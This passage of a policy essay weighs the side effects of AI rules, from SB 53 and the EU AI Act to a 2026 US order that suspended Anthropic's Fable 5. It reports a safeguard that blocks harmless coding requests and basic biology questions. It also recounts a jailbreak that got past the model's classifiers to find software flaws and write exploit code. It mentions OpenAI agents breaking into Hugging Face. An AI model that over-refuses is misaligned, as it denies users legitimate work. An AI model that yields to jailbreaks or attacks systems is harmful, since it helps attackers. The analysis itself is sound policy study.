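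A company that hosts its model can decide who may fine-tune it and for what, but an open-weight developer would have been responsible for training runs by people it did not know. Developers who did not qualify for the exemption would also have had to be able to shut their models down completely, and critics feared this would require a kill switch in every downloaded copy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called much of the commentary a misconception and replied that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers themselves controlled.

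Legislators amended SB 1047's treatment of modifiers more than once. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a version that set the threshold at a quarter of the original compute and required the original developer to give modifiers the information they needed to calculate it. That requirement would have avoided the EU's problem with unknown compute. In August 2024, the bill's author added a spending threshold. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to trigger obligations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third.

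These changes protected nearly everyone who modifies models, but they did less for the companies that release them. Someone who spent $9 million making an open-weight model dangerous had no duties under the bill, and the original developer was the obvious one to blame. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *SB 1047 is Amended* argued that the liability provisions would still make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible". That seems too strong, since a developer could have tested how easily fine-tuning brought out dangerous abilities and released the models that passed. But such a test can't cover every method invented later, so a careful lawyer could well have advised against release.

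The bill was vetoed, so its effects will never be observed. It probably would not have covered any open-weight model of the time, because even the largest known one, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with well under 10^26 operations.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, mostly avoids the problem. In its analysis of a July 2025 version, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but wouldn't have to keep that ability. The final law penalises developers for failing to publish, report or follow their own safety frameworks, but doesn't make them pay for harm that a stranger does with a copy of their model. An open-weight developer can meet those duties about as easily as a closed one.

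SB 53 is less clear than the EU's rules about who counts as a developer after modifying a model. It counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute but has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, so a company that lightly modified someone else's 10^26-operation model might be unsure whether it had become a frontier developer. This will matter more once developers release open-weight models of that size.

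### Meta's European licence terms

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its future multimodal models from the EU. These models handle images, audio or video as well as text. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the models Meta released in April 2025, does not license the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use products that other companies build with the models.

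The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act for its restriction on multimodal models in Europe. But the restriction doesn't follow the compute threshold that triggers the Act's systemic-risk duties. Llama 3.1 405B was well over the threshold, and Meta still offered it in Europe as a text-only model. The licence terms exclude multimodal models of any size. A company trying to avoid the systemic-risk duties would probably have withheld Llama 3.1 405B and offered multimodal models below the threshold.

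The terms would also be a poor way to escape the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a company outside the EU builds a product on a model and sells it in the EU, the developer of the model normally counts as the model's provider. The developer avoids this only by clearly excluding the EU market, including products intended for it. Meta lets Europeans use such products, so its exclusion probably doesn't meet this condition. This is weaker evidence about Meta's motive than the mismatch with the threshold, because the guidelines came out three months after Llama 4.

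Privacy law explains the pattern better. According to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, European regulators had said that Meta might be breaking privacy law by training on data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had also withdrawn generative models from Brazil after a dispute with the country's data-protection authority. Meta may also have hoped to pressure European lawmakers, and The Decoder treats the exclusion as part of a continuing conflict with them.

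Whatever the cause, the exclusion hurts European developers more than European users. A start-up in Berlin may not build on the multimodal models, but a competitor in Boston may build on them and sell the result in Berlin. The terms also caused confusion about models they didn't cover. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether Europeans could use a text-only Llama 3.3 model.

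### Meta's move to closed models

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview. Meta gave safety as a reason. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang* reports that Wang, Meta's head of AI, told Bloomberg that early training had triggered "high risk areas", particularly biological ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the model's chemical and biological capabilities, without safeguards, probably reached the company's "high risk" category. The safeguards Meta added include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which users could undo if they had the weights.

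Meta also had commercial reasons. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4. Meta had since built an expensive research team and planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. It can recoup this spending more easily if customers have to pay to use its best model. A company with these motives would welcome a safety explanation for withholding the weights. The safety report makes Wang's account credible, but we can't tell from it whether Meta would have published the weights of a safer model.

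There is little sign that compute rules caused the change. Keeping Muse Spark closed did not exempt it from the EU's rules, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) records that the company put it on the European market the day it launched. Meta then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026.

Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained about American restrictions on training data in an essay that accompanied Glimmer. Federal testing policy, if anything, favoured open release. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that the Trump administration had decided to exclude open-weight models from its voluntary safety tests.

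In October 2026, Meta kept its most advanced models, Wonder and Wonder Full, closed and published the weights of a less advanced one, Muse Spark Open. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that this fits the AI Act, which exempts open models only if they pose no systemic risk. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives the open model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, it would have used

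6 × (42 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is well under the EU's threshold, which would take about 40 trillion tokens to reach. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could add a lot of compute, so the model might be above or below the threshold.

But a company that sells its best model and gives away a lesser one would do so even without any law. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The exemptions would save Meta too little paperwork to influence the decision much.

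SB 53 could have indirectly influenced Meta's decision. If Meta's framework ruled out publishing a model in the high-risk category, the law would have made that policy legally binding. Nothing Meta has published suggests that this affected its decision.

### When a missing release counts as a side effect

If Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it might help someone make a biological weapon, a safety law that encouraged the decision would have been working as intended. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and for some models, keeping the weights private may be the only reliable way to do that. So we can't count every model that stays closed as an unintended effect of regulation.

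Compute rules have an unintended effect when they lead a developer to withhold a model that there was no safety reason to stop. The developer might be unable to pay for the evaluations, or might not know what a regulator would expect after release. In Europe, withholding such models would also work against one of the AI Act's own aims, since its recitals describe open-source models as contributing to research, innovation and economic growth. The Act partly addresses this by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the compute threshold. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end and the open-source exemptions can apply again.

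Moderately risky models are harder to classify, because the benefit of withholding one depends on what people can already download. Keeping an American model closed achieves little if an equally capable Chinese one is available, and the use of Chinese open-weight models is growing.

Even a justified restriction on open models can harm people who use them for protection. During the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed models restricted cybersecurity work. A rule that kept such models off the internet would make attacks harder, but a company in Hugging Face's position would then need permission from closed developers to use AI in its defense.

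## Do developers withhold products, keep models internal or move abroad?

Meta responded to European law by keeping its multimodal models out of the EU. Companies have also responded to various laws by launching products late, offering reduced versions, using models only internally and moving training to other countries. There is little evidence so far that compute rules have caused delays or moves abroad. Data-protection law explains most of the known delays in Europe, and the best evidence of work moving abroad comes from export controls.

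### How the legal trigger shapes the response

The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer in Paris that moves its training to Texas must still comply if it sells in Europe. It can postpone these duties by launching later, but it can escape them only by giving up its European customers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's EU customers would bring in $20 million a month and compliance would cost $2 million. Leaving the market would cost ten times as much as complying in the first month alone. A two-week delay would cost about $10 million, which might be worthwhile if a rushed launch risked a large fine. Delays should therefore be more common than exits. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the EU AI Act passed, similarly predicted that the size of the EU market would lead companies to build compliant products instead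 of leaving. This reasoning is weaker for a free assistant or an open-weight model, because a company loses little revenue by withholding it.

Selling a reduced version of a product makes sense when one feature causes the legal problem and the company can sell the rest. When releasing a model to outsiders triggers legal duties, a company has some reason to keep the model internal. Moving the work abroad helps only if the law depends on where the work happens or on what crosses a border, as export controls do. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where training takes place, so a company couldn't avoid it by training in Nevada.

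### Late launches in Europe

Markeviciute (2025), in *Consumer waiting game*, writes that major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States, and in some cases nearly a year later. Several AI products have arrived late:

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Law most often blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
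| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | Data protection |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | AI Act |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in the EU, said it had received too little information about privacy. According to the think tank CEPA, Meta sent over two billion notifications in May 2024 about its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts unless they objected, then paused the plan when the same commission opposed it. Meta's AI assistant launched in Europe in 2025. It could chat but not generate images, and Meta said it had not trained it on data from European users.

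Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The law probably did influence Apple's decision. It covered Apple's software for iPhones and iPads but not for Macs, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac, in American English, five months before they could use it on an iPhone. Data-protection law can't explain the gap because it applies to both devices. Apple may still have exaggerated what the Act required. In Fortune (2025), Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative blames companies' delays on uncertainty about fines but adds that companies may also be making a political point about overregulation.

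The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links Apple's EU launch delay to the Digital Markets Act, Meta's to data protection and OpenAI's to the AI Act. None of the AI Act's prohibitions or duties applied until February 2025, so OpenAI could only have been preparing for them. OpenAI also held back its advanced voice mode at first in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so the Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

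The best systematic comparison is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These percentages come to about 41 and 26 releases, so GovAI's total of 68 cases seems to count a release twice if it was affected in both markets. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these cases mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main causes included shortages of computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready.

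GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, also mainly blames the EU's data-protection law in a statement quoted in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

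Britain kept broadly the same data-protection law after it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. The higher rate of delays in the EU might therefore look like an effect of the AI Act. GovAI instead attributes it to more aggressive enforcement of data-protection law and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. The timing supports GovAI, because most of its data come from before the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025. Delays also became less common over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. (Anthropic's worldwide suspension of two models that June was due to American export controls.)

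On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company worried about fines might have responded more strongly after that date, but GovAI's data end two months earlier, and no comparable count appears to cover the period since.

The attributions also rely on public sources, and a company has an incentive to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. The count would miss a company that delayed a model everywhere because of European law, and it gives every release the same weight, although some delays matter far more than others. The most important delay in the EU was the 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. Businesses building on Claude could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day,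 so the delay mainly affected people who wanted to use the chatbot directly.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. This could be because it gave most of its models away, and so lost less revenue by withholding them, or because it was unusually interested in training on posts from its own social networks.

Small companies report much more disruption than GovAI found. The App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, says that six in ten start-ups and small technology firms in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. More than a third of developers there say they have to remove or downgrade features to comply with regulations. These results don't contradict GovAI's 11%, because one late release can affect thousands of firms. Nearly 60% of the small European firms surveyed blamed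 regulations for delays in developing products, but so did 44% of the American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%, though part of it may arise because firms complain more where politicians are already debating regulation.

### China's custom agents

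In July 2026, China's largest AI companies withdrew products just before new rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. The rules are unrelated to training compute. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, a provider must file a safety assessment when it launches such a service or adds features to it, and again when it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the filing before they list the app.

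ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two most popular chatbots, let users create agents with a fixed persona and style of speaking. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that on July 3 ByteDance told Doubao users it would switch the feature off on July 15, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba announced a similar shutdown on July 4. Tencent had already removed custom personas from its Yuanbao chatbot on June 30.

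Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, says the companies ended the features because regulators hadn't yet published detailed standards and the companies didn't know how to comply. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, suggests that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial value. That may have made the decision easier, but it hardly explains why three competitors acted within about two weeks, just as the rules came into force. ByteDance also kept its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and directed Doubao users there, so it hadn't abandoned AI companions.

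Users lost their agents and, in many cases, years of conversation. Business Standard's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Others had modelled their agents on dead relatives. Doubao users could view and export their conversations until October 15, but Qwen users lost access to theirs at the shutdown unless they had saved copies. A user quoted in The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) complained that there was no easy way to export the conversations. Some users uploaded old conversations to other apps to try to recreate their companions.

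The shutdowns partly achieved what the regulators wanted. The rules forbid providers to induce emotional dependence, and some parents were relieved that the companions were gone. But Chen notes that people also used custom agents as tutors and assistants, which the rules exempt as long as they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. The rules also encourage companies to expand companionship services for the elderly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The companies went further than the rules required by shutting down every custom agent, and this worked against the aim of expanding companionship for the elderly. Users had suggested milder measures, such as verifying identities.

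The shutdown may not have protected the most dependent users, because they could move to an app with weaker safeguards than Doubao's. Just Security reports that smaller companion apps kept running and that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the platform "may" verify a user's age.

Companies with hundreds of millions of users gave up a secondary feature because they didn't know how to make it legal. A frontier developer might drop a minor feature if its legal duties were vague. It is much less likely to withdraw its main model, which brings in most of its revenue.

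### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that never releases a model avoids the duties triggered by release but gives up sales, so the model must be useful enough inside the company to justify its cost. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. As internal use becomes more valuable, release-based duties could influence more decisions about whether to release a model.

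*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act, unlike SB 53, does not clearly cover internal models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the market. But under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most models used inside a company, because using them normally means connecting them to tools and data.

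However, the Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and arguably also exempts testing before a system goes into service. Recital 97 also leaves out purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Using a model to write a company's software might or might not count as such a process. If the company uses the model only in its California offices, the Act may not apply at all.

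Even when the Act does apply, a developer has less to report about an internal model. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must give the regulator a detailed report on a model's capabilities and evaluations when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents.

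California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must send the state confidential summaries of internal risks and review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". But the law doesn't define "extensively", and the summaries needn't include the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, even if no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure.

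These provisions apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that kept its model internal would have to send the state little more than incident reports. New York will require large developers to register. Officials will learn from the registrations which companies to supervise, but not which models those companies run internally.

The laws favour internal use, but only slightly for a large developer in California. The developer avoids one public report by not releasing a model, and much of that report would summarise risk assessments it must make anyway if it uses the model extensively. Kwon and Casper analyse the legal texts and do not claim that any company has kept a model internal to avoid its legal duties. No such case appears to be public.

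Companies also keep models internal for reasons unrelated to regulation. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced when it started in June 2024 that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. This was more than a year before SB 53 became law. Other companies restrict models because the models are dangerous, and these precautions don't count as side effects of the rules. GovAI lists Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber among the models that went only to selected organisations in 2026.

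A licensing rule would give developers a stronger reason to use models internally, since a company waiting months for permission to release a finished model could use it in the meantime. Researchers could look for this effect by measuring the time between a model's first internal use and its release. But companies don't have to publish when internal use began, and longer safety testing would also increase the gap.

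### Encryption for foreigners

Encryption provides the longest record of technology companies weakening their products because of a licensing rule. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because it could prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if the secret keys it used to encrypt messages were no longer than 40 bits. If the software used RSA to exchange those keys, the RSA keys could be no longer than 512 bits.

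Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit secret keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the ratio between them was

2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using spare time on his institute's computers. Many Americans used the weaker browser too, because the version with stronger encryption was troublesome to get.

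The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak settings, partly to stay compatible with older software. In 2015, researchers discovered two attacks that exploited these settings, FREAK and Logjam.

In a FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key. The browser should reject this key because it did not request one, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker can break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change what passes between the browser and the website. Many websites kept the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could break it once and use it against many visitors.

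Logjam attacks a different way of agreeing on a secret key, called Diffie-Hellman. It relies on a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so even a browser without the FREAK bug could be vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable websites used one of a few 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of calculations for one of these primes, the researchers needed about a minute to break a connection that used it. About 8% of the secure websites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

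Americans were vulnerable to both attacks, although the restrictions had applied only to exports. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the weak settings. But without the export rules, companies would have had little reason to add those settings.

Compute rules mostly require more safeguards, so they are unlikely to cause an exact repetition. A more plausible risk is that a developer makes a special version for one country and then neglects it. Customers who still depend on that version after the law changes could be left with security problems that the developer has fixed elsewhere.

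### Threats to leave, and actual moves

Encryption companies also moved work abroad. In 1999, the American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary, where local engineers developed strong encryption for foreign customers. American law controlled exports from the United States, so it didn't stop Australians from writing their own software. Foreign competitors grew as well. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States that year.

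AI developers have threatened to leave more often than they have actually left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several European cities. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. That bill never became law, but SB 53 did, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed in San Francisco afterward.

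Moving headquarters would have done little to free developers from state rules. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A company in Texas with customers in New York would still have to comply.

Some companies have moved for reasons other than compute rules. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, probably to get easier access to American investors and technology. Export and investment restrictions may therefore have contributed, but Singapore's commercial attractions could also explain the move.

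Restrictions on chip exports have had a clearer effect on where and how Chinese developers train models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. To compensate for the chips' slower connections to each other, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and sent each token to at most four of the eight-chip servers. These techniques address the H800's main weakness, so the export controls very likely influenced them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

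The controls explain less of V3's overall efficiency. DeepSeek also saved a great deal of computation by using only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. American developers do the same to cut costs, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to do it even with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

Chinese developers have also turned to domestic chips. In 2025, Huawei reported training a model called Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. With 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion training tokens, the model used about

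6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Chinese chips were good enough to train a model just above the EU threshold, but they were harder to use than Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. The Chinese government had been promoting domestic chips for years before the American export controls began in 2022, and it later discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's. The controls probably accelerated a move to domestic chips that the government already wanted.

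Other developers went abroad to use American chips. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of training data and trained a model on rented servers there. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The export controls limited which chips could go to China but generally let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere, so a developer could comply by moving its training abroad while keeping its headquarters and customers in China. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 addresses such rentals.

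## What happened when the United States required a licence for a released model?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law, which also limits the chips Chinese developers can train with, to restrict an American developer's finished models. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department acted because of a reported security flaw, not because of training compute. But no other licensing rule appears to have taken a released AI model off the market, so the case offers unusually direct evidence of the side effects.

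### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

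Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Officials learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, to suspend all access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day but kept its older ones running.

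On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter didn't mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and kept negotiating over access for its other partners.

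### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

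Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. For example, if a company in Chicago gives controlled technology to a German engineer it employs on a work visa, it has legally exported that technology to Germany.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but the foreign engineer in Chicago would still have had access, in breach of the order. Switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply that evening. Americans lost access because the order covered foreigners inside the country and took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A few weeks' notice might have kept many Americans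 connected. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but nobody has shown that Anthropic could have sorted its users in time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

Lawyers also questioned whether the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models'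 reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for the second ground, but finds no precedent for applying it to foreigners from every country.

Using a hosted model may not count as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and that the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

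The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a customer can build a rival model by distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. With a lot of work, a programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

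Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, could count as controlled technology, which would support a ban on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block such answers, a point the two sides disputed.

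### The security case and the improved safeguard

The order was meant to keep foreigners from using the models for cyberattacks, so any reduction in that risk was an intended effect. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5 could produce something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

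Anthropic described the same finding as routine defensive work. After testing other models, it reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the suspension denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers did with the jailbreak, not what a more determined attacker could have done with it.

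The government hasn't published its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. CEPA notes that American and British officials had both examined Fable 5 before its release, which makes it less clear what they learned in the three days afterward.

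The dispute did lead to a better safeguard. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

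Anthropic might have fixed the flaw without the order, since it updates its classifiers regularly. But if Sacks is right that the company had refused to fix it, the order was much of the reason it did. Even if he is wrong, losing its best product gave the company a strong reason to hurry. The value of the fix depends on the earlier dispute, because blocking a technique achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model.

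Anthropic and several large technology companies have since begun drafting a scale to settle such arguments. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure based on Anthropic's evidence, though Sacks would presumably score it much higher.

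Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted after the model returned, and that the model refused basic biology questions. Users also complained about a cap that limited Fable 5 to half of a subscriber's weekly usage. The cap is harder to attribute to the order, which concerned who could use the model, not how much they could use it.

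### What customers, defenders and staff lost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after using it for only three days. *Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the aftermath, cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that few businesses had had time to build much on it. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Most therefore lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model while the suspension lasted.

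Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, claimed far greater harm and sued the government on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that Legion's software team includes Canadians working from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality perfectly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never win back ground lost during the suspension. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the order had sidelined its engineers.

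Legion, the plaintiff, wrote those words to persuade a judge to act quickly. It had managed without Fable 5 until June 9, and its engineers could still use Opus 4.8, so "existential" seems too strong. The risk it described is more convincing as a future problem. Its chief executive asked, in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. A company that has built its product around one model for a year would lose far more than Legion did.

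The order also interrupted defensive work, contrary to its purpose. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to repair software lost it for at least two weeks. So did the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for dangerous abilities. A security expert quoted by the R Street Institute called the order an "own goal" for national defence. The effect depends on how many vulnerabilities the defenders would have repaired in that time, and nobody has published a figure.

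Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the models they had helped to build. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that a lasting ban would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. The government evidently saw the problem, because its letter of June 26 exempted these employees for Mythos 5. There are no reports of staff leaving over the ban, and two weeks was probably too short to change many careers. A deemed-export rule also limits how a developer can use a model internally while it waits for a licence.

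### OpenAI's staged release

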